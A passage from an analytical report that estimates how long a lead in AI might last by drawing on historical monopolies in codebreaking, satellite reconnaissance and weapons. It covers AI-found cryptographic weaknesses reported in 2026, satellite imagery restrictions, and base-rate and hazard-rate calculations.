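Differential cryptanalysis took much longer to reappear. It is a way of finding weaknesses in a cipher by studying how small changes to a message affect the encrypted result. A team at IBM knew of it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew about it and wanted it kept quiet. In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the technique and found that the American standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the team had built the cipher to resist the attack. They had said nothing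 because an explanation would have revealed the technique, and the United States would have lost its advantage over other countries.

| Lead | Began | Ended | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish reading of army Enigma | December 1932 | December 1938 | 6 years | Germany added rotors |
| British reading of Atlantic submarines, first spell | June 1941 | February 1942 | 8 months | Germany added a fourth rotor |
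| US and British reading of Soviet ciphers | about 1946 | October 1948 | about 2 years | The Soviet Union replaced its ciphers |
| Control of Crypto AG | 1970 | 2018 | 48 years | The CIA sold the company |
| GCHQ's public-key method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 41 months | MIT researchers found it |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | at least 16 years | Academics found and published it |

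Sixteen years and 41 months are both times until *public* rediscovery. Soviet codebreakers may have found either method earlier and kept quiet, in which case the real monopolies were shorter. Historians can only time secrets that were eventually revealed, so the table omits any method that is still secret, which biases it toward shorter monopolies. The two cases probably differ partly because more people were looking for public-key cryptography. Commercial computer networks gave researchers a reason to want it in the mid-1970s, whereas few academics outside government were attacking ciphers.

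### The risk in using a secret

Decrypted messages are useful only if someone acts on them, but any action may reveal to the target that its cipher has been broken. In May 1927 the British government read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off diplomatic relations. Moscow then moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, and British codebreakers could no longer read them.

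Britain protected the secret of its codebreaking more carefully in the Second World War. When decrypts located an enemy supply convoy in the Mediterranean, British commanders would often send an aircraft to fly within sight of the ships before attacking, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. These precautions took time, and commanders sometimes let a target go because they had no believable cover story.

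Codebreaking is easier to hide when it is used in negotiation. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan's delegates asked for seven tonnes of large warships for every ten tonnes allowed to the United States. American codebreakers read instructions telling the delegates that they could accept six if pressed. The American delegation held out for six and got it. To Japan this looked like ordinary stubbornness, so using the secret did not expose it. Herbert Yardley, who had run the codebreaking office, revealed it in a book in 1931, and Japan strengthened its ciphers. The use of AI as a bargaining tool might be just as hard to detect.

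A holder that expects rivals to catch up soon has reason to use its secret quickly and accept more risk of exposure. As a made-up example, if each use has a 5% chance of alerting the target, the holder can expect about twenty uses and should save them for important occasions. But if there is also a 10% chance each month that the lead ends for some other reason, a holder that waits a year has only a 28% chance of still having the lead.

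### What AI found in 2026, and what was published

In July 2026 Anthropic published a weakness that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, and that experts had examined HAWK for two years without noticing the problem. Anthropic says people occasionally guided the model. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. Publication ended Anthropic's lead at once, and HAWK was easy to replace because it was still a candidate.

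In November, Google DeepMind announced two ways to reduce the cost of attacking 1024-bit RSA keys, which people should already have replaced. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and longer numbers are safer. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports both methods and says that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. NIST stopped allowing the shorter keys for government signatures after 2013. Publishing the weaknesses therefore gave away little of strategic value, though it put pressure on owners of old equipment who had for more than a decade ignored advice to use longer keys.

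Anthropic's papers of 30 November deal with lattice cryptography, the leading family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the company shared the results with several of them on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The main result is a new attack that would need a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, far more calculation than older attacks. Other results strengthen the case for some lattice systems. By publishing, Anthropic gave up exclusive knowledge of an attack it could not have used. Other researchers can now look for improvements to the attack before anyone has the hardware to run it, and CIRG expects such improvements soon.

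### The discoveries that remain unpublished

A separate set of discoveries is closer to the historical cases. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

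The method has stayed secret so far, but its existence soon became known. On 22 October Birch pointed out that a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI had released included none on cryptography. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by 30 November rumours were spreading online and Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. On 2 December US agencies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting systems in use. The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to switch faster and listed several cryptographic methods for them to remove, but did not say that any were broken.

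The privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, used the list to infer which kind of encryption the hidden discovery might affect. Soghoian mainly complains that official silence left people to act on guesses, which could lead to rushed and expensive upgrades. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first. If it had, the labs have rediscovered an older secret, as academics rediscovered the secrets of GCHQ and IBM, and the American lead began earlier than the public record suggests.

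British forces did not use Germany's Enigma machines, so Britain could exploit their weakness without leaving its own messages open to the same attack. But American banks, companies and agencies use much the same public cryptography as everyone else. If the US government had stayed silent, they would have remained exposed to any rival that made the same discovery, but a public warning to them also reaches every foreign target. Officials announced the problem but withheld the method, giving up part of the lead to protect their own side. Foreign labs also learn from the announcement that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, much as Stalin learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

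Replacement will be uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gives US agencies longer, until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Replacement is slow partly because manufacturers build cryptographic methods into hardware and basic software that take years to change, according to *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests AI models on breaking ciphers.

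Rediscovery could be much faster. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so neither company is likely to have been alone for long, although the United States may still be alone among countries. AI also shortens the work of turning a known method into a working system. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes two record factorisations 16 days apart in September, both using a long-published method, and estimates that AI made the engineering four to eight times faster. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a bolder claim with weaker support. A company founder, who was promoting a public contest at the time, announced that two students with AI agents had taken a weekend to match about 80% of an undisclosed Google result on quantum codebreaking.

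The NSA is considering rules to slow the spread of such findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the proposals include requiring security clearances for researchers and giving the agency a first look at significant results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused this research at the agency's request, according to the story's anonymous sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make these decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research.

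Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but the rules could still gain some time if American labs are the only ones close to these results. They also delay American labs. One source told Reuters that the pause at Anthropic had already lasted nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. That figure describes general ability, and the American discoveries came from unreleased models, so a Chinese lab may need longer than 90 days. But if agencies take until their deadlines, even the most important US government systems will be safe first only if the Chinese lab needs more than three years. A rival will therefore probably find the weaknesses in many systems before their owners have finished replacing them.

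## Satellite reconnaissance: from two superpowers to commercial sale

From August 1960 to April 1962, the United States was the only country that could photograph its rivals from orbit. The monopoly ended after only 20 months because the Soviet Union was already building its own satellites, but everyone else waited much longer. Private buyers could not get images of similar detail until 1986, and they could not get the detail that American spy satellites had reached in the late 1960s until 2015.

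The American lead depended less on secrecy than codebreaking leads did, because a government that learns a satellite is photographing it can only move things indoors or wait for the satellite to pass. In practice, the Soviet Union could end the monopoly only by building its own satellite.

### Corona and Zenit

The CIA and the US Air Force started the Corona programme in February 1958. Each satellite dropped its exposed film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air as it came down by parachute. About a dozen missions failed before one brought back pictures, on 19 August 1960. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all U-2 spy plane flights over the previous four years. Its pictures showed objects as small as about 12 metres across.

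The first Soviet reconnaissance satellite, a Zenit, failed to reach orbit in December 1961. The second went up on 26 April 1962 under the cover name Kosmos 4 and returned its film three days later, a day earlier than planned. The American monopoly therefore lasted 20 months, or 23 if that shortened flight doesn't count, since the next successful one landed on 1 August 1962.

The Soviet Union caught up quickly because it had started early. Its engineers had been studying photographic satellites since 1956, four years before Corona worked, whereas the country made the atomic bomb a priority only after Hiroshima. It also had a more powerful rocket than the Americans. Zenit shared most of its design with Vostok, the capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, so the human spaceflight programme had already done much of the work needed to return a heavy capsule to Earth.

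The United States used its short monopoly well. By September 1961 Corona's photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. On 21 October, during the dispute over Berlin, the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. He did not mention satellites. This public diplomatic use of the photographs came 14 months after the first pictures and six months before the monopoly ended.

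The United States kept most of the benefit of its satellites after the Soviets had their own. Americans had few other ways to see inside the Soviet Union, whereas Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases from maps and newspapers. The first holder of a capability does not necessarily lose its gains when a rival matches it and the monopoly ends. An AI forecasting tool, for example, would still give its owner useful answers after a rival had one too.

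### The countries that followed

More than thirteen years passed between the first Zenit pictures and the first from a third country.

| Country | First successful reconnaissance satellite | Years after Corona |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Kosmos 4, April 1962 | 1.7 |
| China | FSW, November 1975 | 15 |
| Israel | Ofek-3, April 1995 | 35 |
| France, with Italy and Spain | Helios 1A, July 1995 | 35 |
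| India | TES, October 2001 | 41 |

These dates reflect countries' priorities as much as the difficulty of building satellites. France had a civilian satellite with 10-metre resolution in 1986, nine years before its first military one. India was selling civilian images with 5.8-metre resolution by 1996, but it launched the more detailed TES only after the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan revealed how much its army had missed. Israel wanted its own satellites partly because it felt that the United States had not shared enough intelligence during the 1973 war. A country has less reason to build its own satellites if it can buy or borrow most of the images it needs, at least until a supplier fails to provide them.

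### The French proposal of 1978

France also tried to get the same information without building everything itself. In May 1978 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed to the United Nations an international satellite monitoring agency that would check arms agreements and watch crises on behalf of all members. A UN group of experts reported in 1981 that the idea was technically feasible. The agency would begin by interpreting images that member states gave it, then build ground stations to receive data directly from their satellites, and finally launch its own satellites. The experts estimated that even the full version would cost well under one per cent of what the world spent on arms each year.

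Both superpowers opposed the plan. Their 1972 arms treaties already protected "national technical means" of verification, mainly each side's own satellites, and neither side needed an agency to see the other. American and Soviet officials argued that checking a treaty was the business of the countries that had signed it. They also had good reasons to keep their images to themselves. Sharing detailed pictures would have shown every member how much the satellites could see, and so what to hide. It would also have let others decide when to accuse someone of cheating, which a superpower could decide in private if it alone had the evidence.

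The agency's first stage could not work without the superpowers, because almost nobody else had images to contribute. The UN never set up the agency. European governments opened a smaller version in Spain in 1993, which began by interpreting images bought from commercial sellers. So the technology eventually spread to countries without spy satellites through sales rather than an agreement to share it.

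### Lags by resolution

Ground resolution is roughly the size of the smallest thing an image can show. At 10 metres an analyst can find an airfield, at 1 metre count the aircraft on it, and at 30 centimetres tell similar types of vehicle apart. The comparisons below are approximate because engineers measure resolution differently for film and digital images.

| Resolution | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag | On sale to anyone | Commercial lag |
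|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 metres | August 1960 (Corona) | April 1962 (Zenit-2) | 20 months | 1986 (SPOT 1) | over 25 years |
| About 1 metre | July 1963 (Gambit) | November 1963 (Zenit-4) | 4 months | Late 1999 (IKONOS) | 36 years |
| About 30 centimetres | Late 1960s (Gambit 3) | Perhaps around 1980 (Yantar) | Perhaps 10 years or more | February 2015 (WorldView-3) | over 45 years |

The Soviet entry for 30 centimetres is a guess, since Russia has published little about its best cameras. If it is about right, a lag of under two years was typical only of the early 1960s. The Soviets also lagged by six years on satellites that send pictures down by radio instead of returning film. The United States launched one in December 1976 and the Soviet Union in December 1982. These satellites needed advanced digital sensors, and the Soviet electronics industry was weak. An established follower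 that matches one version of a capability quickly can therefore take much longer to match the next, if that version depends on something the follower makes badly.

The commercial lag was different because for most of those decades no company was trying to catch up. A satellite cost hundreds of millions of dollars, few private customers wanted pictures, and film capsules were a poor way to serve them. Governments also kept companies out. The US government did not publicly admit using photographic satellites until 1978, and until 1988 a classified rule barred American civilian satellites from taking pictures sharper than 10 metres.

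The 1-metre case gives a rough idea of how much of the wait was technical. The United States had such images in July 1963 and first licensed a company to sell them in April 1994. The company, a Lockheed business that later became Space Imaging, lost one satellite in a failed launch and successfully launched its replacement, IKONOS, in September 1999. Almost 31 of the 36 years passed before any company had permission to sell the images, and building and launching the satellite took less than five and a half. The split is approximate, since a company in the 1970s would have needed longer to build the satellite and would have struggled to find customers. But it suggests that a company could have sold such images far sooner if a government had allowed it and a market had existed.

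### How images came on the market

The first satellite images that anyone could buy came from Landsat, a civilian satellite that NASA launched in July 1972. Its images could not show anything much smaller than 80 metres, so they were good enough for studying crops and forests but of little military use. France's SPOT 1, launched in February 1986, took images detailed enough to be militarily useful. Two months later the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and newspapers and broadcasters used Landsat and SPOT pictures to show the damaged plant while the Soviet government was still saying very little.

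The Soviet Union soon began selling images too. A state agency offered them at 5-metre resolution from 1987, and by 1992 Russia, short of foreign currency, was selling 2-metre images from cameras built for spying. American companies could not sell such detailed images at the time.

In October 1992 Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which allowed the Commerce Department to license private imaging satellites if their operators protected national security and offered each country's government the images of its own territory. In March 1994 President Clinton issued a directive, PDD-23, under which the government would generally approve a satellite if foreign companies already sold similar images or planned to. The government kept the power, known as shutter control, to order a company to stop taking or selling images of an area for reasons of security or foreign policy.

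Washington then loosened its limits in steps. For years American companies could sell images no sharper than 50 centimetres to ordinary customers, even when their satellites did better. In June 2014 the government agreed to allow 25 centimetres, but only once WorldView-3 had been in service for six months. The satellite reached orbit in August 2014 with a resolution of 31 centimetres, and its owner could not sell full-resolution images to everyone until the following February. A 1996 law also barred American companies from selling sharper images of Israel than foreign companies did, which regulators took to mean 2 metres. They lowered the limit to 40 centimetres in 2020, years after foreign sellers had begun offering images much sharper than 2 metres.

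All these rules follow what foreign competitors offer. A government that controls only its own companies can hold back a product until someone outside its control sells the same thing. After that, the limit mostly reduces its own companies' sales.

Companies eventually offered capabilities that, as far as anyone outside government knows, no spy agency had. In 2017 Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of small satellites, began photographing almost all the world's land every day at a resolution of 3 to 5 metres. Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, counted 97 Planet satellites in orbit in September 2026. Radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, also came on the market. The United States flew an experimental military one in December 1964 and its first operational one in December 1988. By 2008, about 19 years later, radar images with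 1-metre detail from a German satellite were on sale. The Finnish company ICEYE launched a much smaller radar satellite in 2018. In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity used public donations to buy the army the use of one of ICEYE's satellites.

### Access that the seller or its government can withdraw

A buyer of satellite images does not control the satellite, so the supply can be cut off. In 1990, the French company behind SPOT stopped selling images to Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait, while the coalition preparing to attack Iraq kept using them. In October 2001, instead of ordering the company behind IKONOS to stop selling images of Afghanistan, the US government bought exclusive rights to them for about two months, at roughly $1.9 million a month.

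Ukraine lost part of its supply of satellite imagery on 6 March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing, according to Seyler (2025) at ABC News. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery for the US government, closed Ukrainian accounts on an online portal where it shares commercial images it has bought. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that the portal serves more than 55 partner countries and that Ukraine could still buy directly from the companies. Industry sources told the same outlet that the government had never used shutter control to block sales abroad. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reports that Ukrainian users were getting their accounts back by 12 March, a day after talks between the two governments. The decision to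 close the accounts took effect almost at once, but six days was too short to show how well Ukraine could have managed without the portal.

The restrictions of 2026 lasted much longer and affected many more people. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Two days later, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), CNN published satellite pictures of an operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. Planet, whose customers normally get images within hours, first delayed its pictures of the region by 96 hours. On 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks, saying it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 4 April, according to Shakil (2026) at Reuters, it began indefinitely withholding images of the region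 taken since 9 March, because the US government had asked all imagery companies to withhold theirs.

KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking site, points out that Washington had asked, not ordered. AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* notes that US law lets the government restrict any high-resolution imaging company headquartered in the United States. The government did not need to use that power. Planet's main American competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), also limited images of the region. Gohd's *'It probably will start a precedent'* quotes the company as saying that it did so without a specific government request.

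In early July Planet reopened about 250,000 images, the oldest of them almost four months old. *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reports that the images showed damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites. Historians and damage assessors could still use them, but they came too late for anyone who had needed to follow the fighting.

American operations against Iran resumed that month, and the European Union agreed to an American request to delay its free satellite images of the Gulf by 24 hours. The EU cancelled the decision two weeks later. But in October the investigative outlet Bellingcat found that European images of Gaza City and the Israeli coast had been appearing more than a day late since March. AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Commission then admitted to restrictions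 without saying where they applied. By November Planet was limiting access again. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion video which found that the American companies' limits covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no US forces are officially stationed.

The companies agreed partly because the US government is their largest customer, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The same article quotes Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, as saying that China could easily supply images of the same areas. China probably does have that capability. In April 2025 the State Department accused a Chinese satellite company, Chang Guang, of supporting attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces. The company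 denied the accusation. If Iran can get Chinese images, the American restrictions mainly affect journalists, aid agencies and governments that have no such supplier.

Some buyers now pay for more control. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces that Germany has bought exclusive use of dedicated high-resolution satellites, with the data stored in Europe. Planet has also opened a factory in Berlin that could eventually build up to 60 satellites a year, according to its *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026). It is unclear how far this would protect Germany in a dispute with Washington, since the parent company is American.

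A government that uses a closed AI model through its developer's service is in much the same position as Ukraine was with the portal. It can match a rival's abilities for as long as the developer and the developer's government allow it. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model and has enough chips to run it cannot lose access in this way. Estimates of when an AI monopoly ends should therefore give less weight to rented access than to a copy the follower controls.

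### What governments kept for themselves

The best government satellites still see finer detail than anything on general sale. Even with perfect optics, the smallest detail *d* that a telescope can separate from height *h* is

*d* ≈ 1.22 *λh* / *D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of light, about half a thousandth of a millimetre, and *D* is the width of the mirror. WorldView-3 has a 1.1-metre mirror and flies at 617 kilometres, which gives about 34 centimetres, close to its advertised 31. Analysts believe that the largest American spy satellites have mirrors about 2.4 metres wide and come down to roughly 300 kilometres, which gives about 8 centimetres. In August 2019 President Trump published a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site, and outside experts judged its resolution to be about 10 centimetres or better. A company could match that with a bigger mirror or a lower orbit, but the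 first is expensive and the second brings the satellite into thicker air, which slows it down.

Governments also have satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch within seconds, and others that intercept radio signals. Companies now sell a limited form of radio interception, mostly the locations of ships' radars and other transmitters. The sale of photographs did little to spread either capability, and both matter most when an analyst can combine them with photographs.

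The other advantage is control over where the satellite points next. Many customers may want the same few minutes over a battlefield, and an ordinary buyer has to wait behind governments with priority contracts. Large intelligence agencies also have decades of earlier images for comparison and staff who can recognize a missile base under construction. AI can now do some of the work of searching images, including for treaty inspectors, but it still needs recent pictures of the right place.

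## Turning past cases into a base rate

In thirteen past cases, a monopoly on a strategic capability lasted a median of 42 months before a rival demonstrated it too. The shortest lasted four months and the longest 32 years. These durations can serve as a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases.

The table lists the weapons, satellites and codebreaking methods whose start and end dates are reasonably firm. It leaves out codebreaking leads that ended because the target changed its ciphers, since no rival had caught up. It also leaves out the long waits for commercial satellite images, because governments kept companies from selling them.

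| Capability | First holder | Months until a rival had it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | USSR, 1957 | 4 |
| Satellite photographs with 1-metre detail | US, 1963 | 4 |
| Intercontinental missile | USSR, 1957 | 15 |
| Photographs from orbit | US, 1960 | 20 |
| Two-stage thermonuclear bomb | US, 1952 | 37 |
| Practical public-key cryptography | Britain, 1973 | 41 |
| Nuclear-powered submarine | US, 1955 | 42 |
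| Atomic bomb | US, 1945 | 49 |
| Ballistic missile fired from a submarine | USSR, 1955 | 58 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1968 | 60 |
| Reconnaissance satellite that sends digital pictures by radio | US, 1976 | 72 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | US, 1974 or earlier | at least 192 |
| Stealth aircraft | US, 1977 | 386 |

The average is 75 months, much higher than the median, because differential cryptanalysis and stealth pull it up.

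### From a list of lengths to a rate

A forecaster who wants the chance that a monopoly survives for a given time needs a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a monopoly which still exists comes to an end. The simplest method assumes that this rate is constant, so that a monopoly is no more likely to end in its tenth year than in its first. The estimate is then

*h* = *d* / *T*,

where *d* is the number of monopolies that ended and *T* is the total number of years of monopoly observed. The thirteen cases add up to 980 months, or 81.7 years, so *h* is 13 / 81.7, about 0.16 per year. The average length is 1 / *h*, or 6.3 years, and the chance that a monopoly still exists after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). That gives 85% after one year, 45% after five and 20% after ten.

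The one-year figure fits the cases well, since eleven of the thirteen lasted longer than a year, but the five-year figure does not, since only three (23%) lasted longer than five years. Stealth accounts for 39% of the total years, which makes the rate too low for ordinary cases. Without stealth, the average length falls to 4.1 years.

A monopoly that has not yet ended adds its years so far to *T* and nothing to *d*. Leaving such cases out would bias the estimate toward short monopolies. For example, the United States is still the only country to have landed people on the Moon, which it first did in July 1969. Adding those 57 years would bring *T* to 139 and raise the average length to 10.7 years, but the case probably doesn't belong in the pool, because the Soviet Union gave up and for decades nobody else seriously tried.

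The same rule covers a lead that ended for some other reason. Poland read German army messages for six years until Germany improved its machine, and no rival had matched Poland by then. A forecaster estimating how fast rivals catch up should therefore add six years to *T* and nothing to *d*, but one estimating how long an advantage lasts should count this one as ended.

### The same sum with other clocks

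Counting from entry into service instead of first demonstration changes some cases a great deal. The Soviet lead of 15 months in intercontinental missiles becomes an American lead of four months. The American lead in the atomic bomb grows from 49 months to about 77, if the Soviet bomb entered service only at the end of 1951, when the country had a handful it could deliver. But the changes partly cancel out. Using service dates for these two cases, as well as for stealth and multiple warheads, and leaving the other nine cases unchanged raises the average length only from 6.3 to 6.5 years.

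Counting only the years when a rival was seriously trying makes more difference. By that measure, the stealth monopoly lasted about 13 years, the time China took from the start of its serious effort to a first flight, and the average for the pool falls to 4.8 years. This measure is probably better for AI, where several well-funded rivals are already trying.

The choice of cases matters even more. In 2014 Bostrom estimated the gaps in six races between the superpowers at roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for multiple warheads. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The median of his six gaps is 20 months and the average is 2.1 years, a third of the average for the thirteen cases.

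Part of the difference comes from the dates he uses. For intercontinental missiles, he counts four months between entries into service. For human spaceflight, he counts one month from Yuri Gagarin's orbit to a suborbital American flight, although the first American didn't reach orbit until ten months after Gagarin.

Bostrom also mentions much older monopolies. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took about eleven centuries to master porcelain. Either case would outweigh all the others in the pool. He thinks knowledge has spread faster over time, which is a good reason to leave both out.

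| Cases and clock | Ended | Years observed | Rate per year | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen cases, first demonstrations | 13 | 81.7 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Service dates for four of them | 13 | 84.9 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| Stealth counted only while China was trying | 13 | 62.5 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Without stealth | 12 | 49.5 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| With the Moon landing, still open | 13 | 139 | 0.09 | 10.7 |
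| Bostrom's six races | 6 | 12.8 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

### What economists have measured

Economists have timed the spread of technology in larger samples, though mostly outside weapons and intelligence. The closest match to the length of a monopoly is the time between a new product's introduction and the entry of competitors. In *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured this for 46 major innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. They think it fell mainly because knowledge and skills began to move more easily between firms, and partly because markets grew.

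Their figure of 3.4 years is very close to the median of 3.5 years (42 months) for strategic capabilities. The agreement may be partly luck, since they count from when the product goes on sale, which leaves out any time the company had it in secret.

Rivals usually know what a company has done long before they can match it. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If his firms were typical, rivals spent most of the 3.4 years on something other than finding out what the leader had done. The Soviet Union likewise had a detailed description of the atomic bomb's design almost four years before its own test.

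Using other people's knowledge takes longer than getting it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace how ideas spread and finds that the most common lag between firms is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations probably overstate the delay somewhat, because a firm has to finish and publish its own work before it can cite anyone.

Studies that compare countries find much longer lags. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over two centuries, and found that they arrived an average of 45 years after invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and puts the average at 41 years. Both find that lags have been getting shorter.

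A monopoly ends when the first rival gets the capability, but both figures average over every country in the sample, so neither is a good guide to how long a monopoly lasts. Later countries can take far longer than the first rival. The Soviet Union had a reconnaissance satellite 20 months after the United States, while India had one 41 years after the United States.

The studies of countries are more useful for what happens after a technology arrives. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries now get new technologies sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how widely they use them has grown. The 2022 version estimates both measures for 25 technologies in 139 countries. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the gap between countries'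 levels of use shrinks by about 4% a year, so it takes about 17 years to halve. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. A government could therefore get an AI forecasting tool soon after its rival and still use it much less for years.

### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

Horowitz's two requirements for adopting a military innovation, money and organisational change, vary by weapon. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that nuclear weapons needed a great deal of money but little reorganisation, so a state that could pay for them could adopt them. Their cost also fell as more scientists learned the work. Aircraft carriers needed both money and reorganisation, and most navies instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them.

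The inventor of a technology can also fail to make the organisational changes needed to exploit it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used the ship as a mobile airfield. He expects AI from commercial companies to spread quickly among armed forces, but he expects the first holder to keep its advantage longer if the AI comes from defence research or needs computing power that only the richest can afford.

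In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) reject the common assumption, which they also find in Horowitz, that the hardware itself is easy to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An imitator now needs very specialised laboratories, machine tools and workers. Much of the knowledge is also tacit. People learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down, so spies cannot steal it as a document. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, because few records remained and most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left.

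Their main evidence is a comparison of two countries that tried to catch up with a rival's military technology. Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced battleship of its time, in three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design and held back research on turbines. China had far more access to foreign technology, through trade and hacking, but its stealth fighter was still inferior to the American F-22 twenty years after China started work on it.

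Two cases are not many, and Gilli and Gilli judge them by whether the follower performed as well as the leader, which is a harder test than having a first working version. But China was slower on the easier test too, taking about 13 years to fly a stealth aircraft at all. The pool of thirteen also gives their argument some support, since the three hardware leads that began after 1965 lasted 60, 72 and 386 months, longer than any earlier hardware lead. But the Soviet economy was weakening in those years, so complexity may not be the whole reason.

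Other scholars have objected that a country determined enough to copy a weapon will manage it. Mauro Gilli replied in an interview with Gady (2019) that some production skills take decades to learn however much a government wants them. He pointed out that China's most advanced aircraft engines still exploded in ground tests. That example is now out of date. *Eagle v Dragon* quotes an analyst at a US Air Force think-tank who judges China's engines to be close in quality to those from NATO countries, so a lack of tacit knowledge delayed China for a long time but did not stop it.

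Weapons may therefore have become harder to copy during the same century that commercial products became easier to copy. AI tools for bargaining or forecasting look more like commercial products. Gilli and Gilli argue that civilian factories no longer help a country build advanced weapons, because the skills needed have become too specific. But a general-purpose AI model can both write advertisements and analyse a treaty, so a company that has built one for ordinary customers has already done much of the work on a strategic tool. Tacit knowledge could still slow followers if training the best models depends on skills that only a few teams have.

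### How far to trust the pooled rate

A standard 95% interval around the average of 6.3 years runs from about 4 to 12 years. That is too narrow, because it treats the thirteen cases as independent. Eleven are between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, which each often used the same laboratories and rocket programmes for one capability after another. If the thirteen cases are only as informative as five independent ones, the interval widens to about 3 to 19 years.

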